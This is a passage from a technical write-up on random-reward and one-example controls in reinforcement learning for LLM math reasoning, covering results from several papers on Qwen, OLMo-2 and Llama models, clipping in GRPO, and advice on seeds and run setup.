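The pattern did not hold for other model families. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but at most 0.4 from any other reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained at most 7.4 points, and only from the more informative rewards. Some of the other rewards lowered scores by up to 11.5 points across these two models. Even within the Qwen family, random rewards were the least dependable. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward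 except the random one, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve under random rewards only after 100 steps.

The gain from random rewards also depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, about five more than random rewards did. On the newer AIME 2025, the gains from rewards other than correct ones shrank to 4.5 points or less.

### Code reasoning

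Shao and colleagues found that training had brought out a skill they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its solution and then predicts the program's output, although it has no way to run code. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training, and in about 90% or more after training with any of the spurious rewards.

Code reasoning went together with accuracy. The untrained model was right in 60.9% of the responses that contained code and 28.0% of those that did not. These figures reproduce the starting score:

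$$0.65\times 60.9+0.35\times 28.0=49.4$$

They also limit how much of the gain can be explained by the model using code more often. If the model had used code in 90% of its responses without becoming more accurate either with or without code, it would have scored 57.6%. If it had used code every time, it would have scored 60.9%. After random-reward training it scored 70.8%, about ten points higher, so something else must have improved too. Answer format is an obvious candidate, since about a fifth of the untrained model's responses had no answer that the scoring program could read.

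Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the average gain across rewards to problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. That share is higher than the arithmetic above would suggest for random rewards, but it includes all improvements on those problems, such as a readable final answer, whereas the arithmetic counts only the effect of the switch.

The forced Python opening added 15.0 points without any training, and accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to encourage code itself. These interventions are better evidence that code helps than the correlation between code and accuracy, which could arise because the model writes code mainly for easier problems. The prompting result also shows that a prompt can produce a large part of the gain from random-reward training, as one would expect if the training mostly changes how often the model uses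 a skill it already has. But the same opening hurt other models, so code reasoning can't explain gains on every model.

### Random rewards at different stages of pre-training

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, size and training data, so it is hard to say why only one improves. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B. Its developers released checkpoints from pre-training, which used mostly web text, and from mid-training, a shorter stage with more curated and task-focused data. Mao and colleagues trained 37 of these checkpoints on synthetic arithmetic word problems for 500 steps, with four seeds per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for random rewards.

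They describe three stages. A dormant checkpoint barely improves under correct or random rewards. A receptive checkpoint improves a lot under correct rewards but little under random ones. An autodidactic (self-taught) checkpoint can also improve a lot under random rewards. The table shows their example of each stage. Every column except the last gives means or starting scores.

| Stage | Tokens seen | Starting score (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best final score, random rewards (%) |
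|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion (end of pre-training) | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion more, in mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5 |

The mean gain was 26.8 points, but no run gained close to that amount. Four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four finished between 2.5% and 17.5%.

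The autodidactic stage is also less consistent than its name suggests. Over the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three. The loss of 11.8 points came eight billion tokens after the gain of 26.8. Of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 15 finished at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs in pre-training. The transition looks fairly clear in a plot of the best seed at each checkpoint, but the mean score sometimes rises and sometimes falls with random rewards.

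The choice of scoring method can also change the result. The main extractor accepts an answer in several forms and, if it finds none of them, takes the last number in the response. Mao and colleagues also applied a strict extractor that accepts only the answer line requested in the prompt. All 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50% under the strict extractor, and 11 of them scored zero. These models often gave the right number but ignored the requested format, so whether they show gains depends on which of two reasonable definitions of a correct answer is used.

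Starting scores can also depend on how answers are extracted. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training often answered the question, then invented another one and kept writing, so the extractor could pick up a number from the invented question. When the team cut each response off at the next question, the checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. A large part of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering. The team did not rescore all the trained models this way, so it is unknown how large that part was.

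### The same rollouts for two learners

One checkpoint could benefit more than another because a better model writes more correct responses, so a coin flip rewards more of them. To separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the checkpoint being trained, Mao and colleagues had the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write a fixed set of rollouts. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with identical coin flips, in 16 matched repetitions.

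| Rollouts written by | Model trained | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

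The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. Both learners saw the same responses and rewards, so the difference must come from the learner. The 80.0% score in the table is unrepresentative, because it came from one run of 16 and the next best run in that group reached 44.0%.

The means are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the two learners' mean gains was −5.1 to 14.8 points with rollouts from the pre-training checkpoint and 3.3 to 19.0 points with rollouts from the mid-training checkpoint. Only one of the team's six preplanned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when trained on the other checkpoint's rollouts. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the two learners respond differently, but weaker evidence that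 the mid-training checkpoint is more likely to improve.

Cutting responses off at the next invented question reverses the starting order, with the pre-training checkpoint at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. With random rewards, the pre-training checkpoint then falls to 28.8% or 21.2% on average, depending on the rollouts, and the mid-training checkpoint rises to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two checkpoints still respond differently to random rewards under this scoring rule, but the one that benefits is the one that started out worse.

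### Who benefits from random rewards

One explanation for the gains is contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the effect in layers that retrieve memorized answers, and Wu and colleagues found no steady gain from random rewards on arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Contamination does not easily explain the OLMo-2 results, because the word problems were newly generated. However, mid-training did include similar school arithmetic, so familiarity with a type of problem may be enough to produce gains.

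Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model is on the task. They used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from its reasoning model R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. In a run without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early epochs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without clear progress.

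These runs show that random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family, but they are weaker evidence against contamination as an explanation for the gain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled model's Llama base and the teacher whose outputs it learned from. The smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, didn't improve. If it is contaminated, then contamination isn't sufficient for a gain, but the distilled Llama model might still have needed it to improve.

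To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues propose a model of reward misalignment. Take a group of G rollouts, of which n_c are correct. With correct rewards, the correct rollouts lie above the group's mean reward by a total of

$$\Sigma^{\text{ideal}}=n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

This total is the useful signal in the group, before division by the standard deviation. Coin flips reward some wrong rollouts and fail to reward some correct ones, and the damage Δ is the amount of useful signal lost as a result. Its mean and variance are

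$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 12 × 4 / 16 = 3 when 12 are correct and 8 × 8 / 16 = 4 when 8 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve.

But the expected damage equals the ideal signal. In the group with 12 correct rollouts, correct rewards would give a signal of 3 and coin flips remove 3 on average, which leaves zero. In the group with eight, both values are 4, which also leaves zero. This holds for every value of n_c because a fair coin is as likely to reward a wrong rollout as a correct one. A stronger model loses less signal only because correct rewards would have given it a smaller signal.

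The variance is more informative. It is 0.75 when 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and 1 when eight are, so the random push for or against correct answers is smaller when most rollouts are correct. That could explain why Chen and colleagues saw smoother curves for models that start near 70% than for models that start near 50%. The smaller variance explains why a strong model suffers less harm, but not why it gains. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with four correct rollouts has the same expected damage and variance as one with 12. Chen and colleagues' refinement, which divides the damage according to whether wrongly rewarded or wrongly unrewarded rollouts dominate, changes how the damage is distributed but leaves the average signal at zero.

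The OLMo-2 results don't support starting accuracy as a general predictor either. One mid-training checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, while another, taken eight billion tokens later, started at 19.0% and lost 11.8. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al.) uses pass@k on the target task instead. That may be a better guide, because a model with low accuracy can still produce correct answers often enough for training to favour them.

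In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues dispute that random rewards consistently improve accuracy. They argue that because the average gradient is zero, accuracy averaged over seeds should stay flat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, which stay close to the true policy gradient. RLOO, for example, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not clip. Accuracy changed considerably with GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization, which both clip. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

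Oertell and colleagues also ran a test without a language model, in which a policy chose between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not. They attribute the changes in accuracy to the shortcuts in GRPO. Measuring how much clipping contributes requires a separate experiment.

The seeds that moved in opposite directions fit the OLMo-2 results, where one checkpoint produced both large gains and large losses. The flat curves for RLOO and REBEL fit less well with the shared-rollout experiment, in which Mao and colleagues used no clipping and still saw individual runs move by tens of points. Their derivation also shows that a zero average gradient doesn't guarantee flat accuracy. Much of the disagreement may come from the size of each random step, which is smaller with larger batches because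 they average out more of the randomness in the rewards. Mao and colleagues updated on four rollouts to a single prompt at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues, following the settings of the original Qwen experiment, used a batch size of 128 and 16 rollouts per prompt.

Random rewards seem able to produce large gains in some runs on several kinds of model, including OLMo and Llama, but a gain in the average across runs is much less common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is the best-documented case, and even there the results depend on the algorithm, the prompt and possibly the seed. No published predictor is reliable enough to replace running the control on the model in question.

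### Setting up the run

The control should differ from the main run only in the reward. This is easy to get wrong. Mao and colleagues added a small extra term to the loss in their random-reward runs but not in their correct-reward runs, so their comparison changed both the reward and the loss.

Any other part of the recipe that uses the verifier can also leak information about correctness into training. Dynamic sampling, for instance, has to use the coin flips to decide which prompts to drop, or that information will enter through the choice of problems. Stopping when validation accuracy peaks lets it in too. In the OLMo-2 mid-training runs with random rewards, 35 of 96 reached 50% at some scheduled evaluation but only 15 finished there, so keeping each run's best checkpoint would more than double the number of successes. Fixing the final step in advance avoids this.

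A fair coin is the simplest choice, but it can produce updates from more groups than the main run does. If a model is right 10% of the time and writes eight rollouts per prompt, about 57% of groups contain both right and wrong answers and produce an update. With a fair coin, more than 99% of groups get mixed rewards and produce one. A coin that rewards 10% of rollouts would match the main run more closely. The results at different odds suggest that the choice of odds mainly affects training speed, which matters in a short run.

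### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds a control needs depends on what it is supposed to rule out. Large gains can be rare, so a few seeds may miss them. On the final OLMo-2 mid-training checkpoint, the first eight random-reward runs on ordinary arithmetic problems all finished at 23.5% or below, from a start of about 20.5%. Mao and colleagues then ran 24 more seeds, and three of them finished at 38.0%, 75.5% and 78.0%. The mean over all 32 runs was 14.0%, and 15 runs ended at 5% or lower. Eight seeds were therefore too few to show that this checkpoint could make large gains from random rewards, and the best run's gain of almost 58 points was not typical.

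If a fraction q of runs make large gains, the probability that none of n runs does so is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the number of seeds needed for a 95% chance of at least one large gain.

| Share of runs with a large gain | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 12.5% | 23 |
| 5% | 59 |

Estimating the mean also takes many runs when the results are this scattered. The eight random-reward runs had a mean gain of 26.8 points with a standard deviation of about 33 points, so a conventional 95% interval for the mean gain is about −1 to 54 points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take around 40 seeds.

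Small samples can also make recipes look different when they aren't. In an early experiment with five seeds per setting, Mao and colleagues compared groups of four and eight rollouts under random rewards. Across three checkpoints, five of the 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, and none of the 15 with groups of eight did. In an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs over a wider range of settings, the success rates had been almost the same, at 11.4% and 10.9%.

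These numbers come from small, noisy updates, and runs with large batches may vary much less. Five seeds for each reward is a sensible start. If all five random-reward runs finish within a couple of points of each other, more seeds will add little. If one of them rises or falls sharply, 20 or more may be necessary. Correct-reward runs need repeating too. At one OLMo-2 checkpoint, three of the four finished between 22.5% and 26.5% and the other reached 90.5%.

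The results should include the mean, each run's final score, and the number of runs that fell below the starting score. The best seed's score is worth reporting only as evidence of what the model can reach.

### Reading the result

If the random-reward runs gain on average nearly as much as the correct-reward runs, accuracy on that model and benchmark is weak evidence of how well a recipe learns from a reward. If they gain about half as much, the benchmark still provides some evidence, but a difference of a few points between two recipes could come from learning from the reward or from whatever raises accuracy under random rewards. If the mean gain is near zero but a few runs show large jumps, the model can reach a much higher score without information about correctness, but the recipe doesn't get it there reliably.

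If performance stays flat or falls in the random-reward control, the gain under correct rewards depended on information in those rewards, at least for that recipe and number of steps. This doesn't show that the model learned a new skill, because correct rewards may only have selected an existing skill that random rewards couldn't select consistently.

Random updates can also destroy a gain after it appears. Mao and colleagues gave one OLMo-2 checkpoint correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the remaining 450. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1.0% and 3.0%. If a control's final score matches its starting score, the model may still have learned a useful behaviour and then lost it. This is a reason to save intermediate scores, even though the comparison should use the final one.

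## Running a one-example control

A one-example control cuts the training set to a single problem, copied until it fills every batch. It keeps the verifier and the correct answer, so the reward still separates right answers from wrong ones. This tests whether a gain depended on the training set, while a coin-flip control tests whether it depended on the reward. If a model gains as much from one problem as from a thousand, the other 999 added no improvement that the benchmark can detect.

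One problem can still supply a lot of feedback. With 128 copies per batch and eight rollouts per copy, the verifier scores 1,024 responses at every step, or about two million over 2,000 steps.

### One problem against 1,209

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how far they could shrink an RLVR dataset. They drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on all of them, on two, or on one. They saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average over six mathematics benchmarks.

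| Training set | Problems | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind-pressure problem | 1 | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Circle problem | 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepScaleR subset | 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The reported gains are probably too large. Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores favours the trained models, and saving the untrained model at a different numerical precision alone raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%. But these issues affect every training set in the table, so they don't explain why training on one problem did as well as training on 1,209.

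### A problem the model could almost solve

In the wind-pressure problem, the pressure P on a sail varies with its area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds:

$$P=kAV^3,\qquad k=\frac{4}{2\cdot 8^3}=\frac{1}{256},\qquad V=\sqrt[3]{\frac{32\cdot 256}{4}}=\sqrt[3]{2048}\approx 12.699$$

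The untrained model usually gets as far as the cube root but gives varying values for it. In 128 samples, 57.8% of the answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. The dataset's label is 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer that the model seldom gave. The model could still learn from it, because at that rate about 41% of groups of eight responses contain at least one that is rewarded.

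Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100. The model had learned to round a cube root inaccurately, and its MATH-500 score had roughly doubled by the end of training. It can't have learned the algebra, geometry and number theory on that benchmark from a single problem that it could nearly solve already.

### Choosing the problem

Wang and colleagues chose their problems with the help of the full dataset. They first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in each epoch (one pass through the data). They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied:

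$$v_i=\mathrm{var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E})$$

Here s is the model's average accuracy on problem i in each of the E epochs. The wind-pressure problem ranked first and the circle problem thirteenth. The team acknowledges that one-example training saves no computation and may need more.

The variance ranking mattered less than one might expect, since training on the problem with the lowest variance of all still reached 72.2% on MATH-500. The choice of problem did matter. The team published scores for 14 single problems, taking each run's best MATH-500 checkpoint. The best score was 74.4% and the median was 67.1%, while the full subset reached 75.2% by the same rule. The match in the first table comes from a problem near the top of the 14, and a typical problem fell about eight points short of the full subset. The two lowest scores, 54.0% and 45.0%, came from a problem with a wrong label and one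 that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

The topic of the training problem poorly predicted which topics improved. Training on one number theory problem brought the model to 66.1% on the number theory questions in MATH-500, while training on one precalculus problem brought it to 82.3% on those questions. This is easier to explain if training changes the model's general habits than if it teaches the content of the problem.

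### Gains after the problem is solved

Test scores kept rising long after the model had learned to answer its one training problem. The six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when the model trained on the wind-pressure problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the circle problem. By step 1,860, the model was answering the wind-pressure problem with correct working mixed into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems were still readable and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

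Once every rollout is right, the reward provides no training signal. But Wang and colleagues' recipe also includes an entropy term, which encourages less predictable output and so causes an occasional mistake. If seven rollouts are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each right one about +0.38, so a rare mistake produces a strong correction. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solved problem limits exploration by penalising new ways of writing that lead to a wrong answer, but they leave a rigorous test to future work.

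A rising test curve in an ablation therefore isn't evidence that the model is still learning from new data, because the curve can rise for more than a thousand steps without any new problems.

### Changing the label

Wang and colleagues also trained on the wind-pressure problem with different labels.

| Label | How it relates to the model's answers | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | The original label, slightly wrong | 74.8 |
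| 12.7 | Correct to one decimal place | 73.4 |
| 4 | Wrong, but the model sometimes gives it | 57.0 |
| 929725 | Wrong, and the model never gives it | 64.4 |

The gap between the first two labels is too small to interpret, since the original label gave 74.0% elsewhere in the paper with the same settings. With a label that the model never produces, no rollout earns a reward, so the remaining gain must come from other parts of the loss, chiefly the entropy term. With a label of 4, the model learned the wrong answer and finished 17.8 points below the run with the original label. It therefore still matters which answer earns the reward in one-example training, so a one-example control can't replace a random-reward control.

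Corrupting 60% of the labels in the full subset lowered the six-benchmark average only from 35.9% to 34.6%. Corrupting 90% lowered it to 31.2%, although about 120 problems still had correct labels. That is below the 35.0% from training on the wind-pressure problem alone.

### How much of the gain is format

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ask whether one-example training only corrects the model's answer format. They train with a format reward, which here rewards any answer the verifier can parse. They also train on only the last step of the wind-pressure problem, with the prompt "Calculate ∛2048".

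| Training set | What earns a reward | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind-pressure problem | Any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Wind-pressure problem | The labelled answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Cube root only | The labelled answer | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| 1,209 problems | Any readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems | The labelled answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

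The format reward reproduces 80% of the one-example gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the gain in the average. It reproduces 77% and 61% of the corresponding gains from the full subset. Most of the gain from either training set therefore did not require checking any answers.

"Format" here is broad enough to include repetition, which is a more likely fault in the untrained model than putting correct answers where the scoring program doesn't look. In about 40% of its MATH-500 responses, the untrained model ended up repeating itself, which can keep it from reaching an answer. A reward for any readable answer discourages that. The program was not missing correct answers elsewhere in the responses. When QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen model, judged whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, it gave the untrained model 35.8%, almost the same as the program's 36.0%.

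By step 60, the share of responses with a boxed answer had already risen from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy had reached 69.8%. The remaining 1,800 steps added 4.2 points of accuracy without increasing the share of boxed answers. That later gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, as is the 5.8-point gap in average score between the format reward and the labelled answer. The cube root result suggests that this extra gain needs a problem with several steps. Wang and colleagues think that longer reasoning leaves more room for exploration.

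Even the extra gain may come from elicitation. Wang and colleagues put the wind-pressure problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt as a worked example, without any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, almost seven eighths of the gain from one-example training, which reached 79.2%. The 1.5B model rose only to 59.0%. Prompting with a worked example also takes far less compute than training, which makes it a practical control.

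### Other base models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, using the same wind-pressure problem. The last column shows the gain from training on that one problem divided by the gain from training on 1,209 problems.

| Base model | Untrained average (%) | One problem (%) | 1,209 problems (%) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
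| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Only the two Qwen2.5-Math base models do nearly as well with this one problem as with the full subset. The other models do better with the full subset, although 16 problems were nearly enough to match it for Qwen2.5-1.5B (21.0%) and the DeepSeek model (47.9%). The wind-pressure problem may also be a poor fit for some models, since the team picked it from a ranking made on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

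The Llama result is weak evidence in either direction. Wang and colleagues write that training on one or a few problems matches or surpasses training on the full subset for this model, and training on two problems reached 21.0%. But the full subset gained only 2.3 points, so matching it took little improvement. Almost every Llama run also began to get worse before step 200, so the published scores are peaks from early in training.

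Shao and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained ten models on the wind-pressure problem for 100 steps and found consistent gains on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, none on Llama and OLMo. They report a smoothed score at the final step, whereas Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint, so a run that peaks early and then declines can count as a small gain for Wang's team but not for Shao's. Shao and colleagues also left out the entropy term, and they note that the set-up can matter a lot. Their run brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, while a checkpoint that Wang's team had trained on the same problem scored 71.2%. When a one-example run fails, the cause may be the recipe or the problem rather than the model.

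*Mirage or Method?*, by Wu and colleagues, describes more generally where one example is enough. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, and found that minimal training worked mainly on tasks where the model already had high pass@k. On unfamiliar tasks, one example tended to help only with its own kind of task, while ordinary training still worked. Training with correct rewards on a full set of logic puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6% on SynLogic, a benchmark of similar puzzles. Datasets can therefore produce much larger differences in score there than on MATH-500.

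### Polymath learning

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended one-example training beyond mathematics, calling it "polymath learning". They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem for 140 steps and compared the result with training on the MATH dataset, which has roughly 8,000 problems, and on LIMR, a selection of 1,389 problems from MATH. They evaluated the models on eight subject groups, including physics, biology and engineering.

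They chose one natural problem from each of seven branches of mathematics, using scores that again required a training run on the full dataset. They also had stronger models write about 500 problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and kept those that needed the widest range of mathematical skills. In the best of these, Synthetic Prime, the model must calculate how many photons of 400-nanometre light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA.

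| Training | Mathematics (%) | Average of eight subject groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.4 | 6.4 |
| MATH, about 8,000 problems | 37.2 | 19.5 |
| LIMR, 1,389 problems | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| One natural problem (range over seven) | 15.5 to 38.8 | 23.8 to 29.2 |
| Synthetic Prime | 38.3 | 30.8 |

For six of the seven natural problems, training on that problem alone brought the model's mathematics score within two points of the scores from both large datasets. Training on the geometry problem left the model worse at mathematics than when it started. The more striking claim is that training on one problem gives a higher average score than training on thousands. This is partly because training on a large mathematics dataset overfits, as Li and colleagues observed in their training curves.

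Another possible explanation is that the untrained model was probably failing to give readable answers. It scored 5.1% in biology and 0.0% in general science, although many of the questions are multiple-choice and guessing among ten options would score about 10%. Putting the algebra problem in the prompt as a worked example, with no training, raised the average to 19.4%, level with training on all of MATH. The work on answer extractors also gives good reason to expect format to have large effects on such benchmarks.

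Synthetic Prime also seems to have a wrong label. With the constants in the problem, two photons supply about 598.5 kJ/mol and the bonds require 600, so the strict answer is three, but the label is two. Like the wind-pressure problem, it was an excellent training example despite its inexact answer.

The main results all come from Qwen2.5-7B, with other models in an appendix, and Li and colleagues say they tested only a small set of problems. They also trained the same model with Proximal Policy Optimization. Training on Synthetic Prime gave a score of 30.3%, about the same as under GRPO, but the score from training on the MATH dataset rose from 19.5% to 26.2%. Changing only the algorithm therefore reduced the advantage of one problem over thousands from 11.3 points to 4.1.

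### Setting up the control

The control should use problems that the base model solves sometimes, which can be identified by sampling a few dozen answers per problem, without a run on the full dataset. Because the result depends so much on the problem chosen, it is better to do separate runs on several problems. Drawing five at random from those that qualify, and reporting all five results, avoids presenting the luckiest problem as typical. As in a random-reward control, each run should have the same number of steps as the main run and be judged by its final score.

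Once the model solves its one problem 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight responses contain a mistake, so dynamic sampling has to generate about 25 groups for each one it keeps. If dynamic sampling is turned off for the control, the full-dataset run also needs to be repeated without it so that both runs use the same recipe.

### What a match means for an ablation

When training on one problem matches training on the full dataset, the result most clearly affects ablations that compare datasets. Suppose dataset A beats dataset B by three points on MATH-500, but single problems from either one do about as well as the whole dataset. Then the variety in A and B contributed little, and the three-point gap isn't evidence that A teaches more mathematics. The gap could come from how quickly each dataset corrects the answer format, how many of its problems produce mixed groups, or chance.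 In Wang and colleagues' experiments, swapping one usable problem for another changed the score by up to ten points.

The same reasoning applies to claims that a small, well-chosen dataset is as good as a large one. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), models trained on datasets of different sizes reached similar accuracy on MATH and Minerva Math, except when the dataset had eight problems. If almost any dataset leads to the same score, matching that score isn't evidence that a selection method works. The method needs to beat random selections of the same size, preferably on a task where training on one problem isn't enough.

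A match is much weaker evidence about ablations of the loss, the clipping range or the group size, because one-example training still gives the model correct feedback on a thousand responses per step, and one loss may use that feedback better than another. A match also does not show that the larger dataset is useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.6% on AIME 2025 after training on 1,209 problems and 10.8% after training on one, and a longer run or a harder benchmark might widen that gap.

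If training on single problems falls well short of training on the full dataset, even though the model was earning rewards on those single problems, variety in the data probably contributed. It is then worth comparing datasets on that model and benchmark. But the extra problems may only have led the model to use more of the methods it already had, so the gap alone doesn't show that it learned new ones.

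## Testing a recipe choice when the reward carries no information

The random-reward and one-example controls change the reward or the data while keeping the recipe fixed. Comparing recipes under a random reward tests an ablation more directly. Suppose a team trains a model with recipe A and recipe B, rewards both by coin flip, and finds that A's runs finish five points higher on average. The rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the five-point gap can't come from learning from them and must be an effect of the recipe choice itself.

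The most disputed case is clipping, the limit on how far an update can usefully push a token's probability. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping causes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains under random rewards. Chen and colleagues ran similar experiments and concluded that clipping does not cause them.

### Why the average advantage is zero

Most of the model's answers are right, so a coin flip mostly rewards right answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that this does not explain the gains. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so rollouts without a reward get a negative advantage, and most of those are right too.

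The subtraction also forces the advantages in a group to add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=\frac{\sum_i r_i-G\,\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=0$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, so the G advantages sum to zero. (If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.) A random reward does not depend on the response, so every rollout in the group has the same expected advantage. These G expected advantages also sum to zero, so each must be zero, giving E[A] = 0.

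The advantages sum to zero even if the coin is biased. For example, if one rollout out of 16 gets the reward, its advantage is about +3.87 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each.

Without clipping, a token's contribution to the update is its advantage times the gradient of its ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. If the advantage is independent of the ratio, the average contribution is

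$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho]=0$$

Single updates still move the model, but they have no preferred direction.

### How clipping changes the average

Clipping removes some of the pushes and leaves others, so they no longer cancel. In one example, the clipping limit is 0.2, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote the rollout is equally likely to have an advantage of +1 or −1.

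| Current probability | Ratio | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if the advantage is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.7 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.010 | 1.0 | Up | Down | Zero |
| 0.013 | 1.3 | None | Down | Down |

Shao and colleagues derive the general form. Let μ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Negative advantages contribute −μ, since the overall mean is zero. The average gradient is then

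$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

So clipping does give random rewards a non-zero average gradient, and its direction is back towards the policy that wrote the rollouts.

The derivation needs a rollout's advantage to be independent of its ratio. This roughly fits the experiments of Shao and colleagues, who collected 1,024 rollouts at a time (16 for each of 64 prompts) and updated the model on batches of 128. Before the model trained on a given rollout, updates on other rollouts had changed its ratio, but its own reward had not yet affected it. If a recipe trains on the same rollouts several times, earlier passes have probably already raised the probability of a token with a positive advantage, so the cancellation inside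 the clipping range is no longer exact.

### Why likely tokens come out ahead

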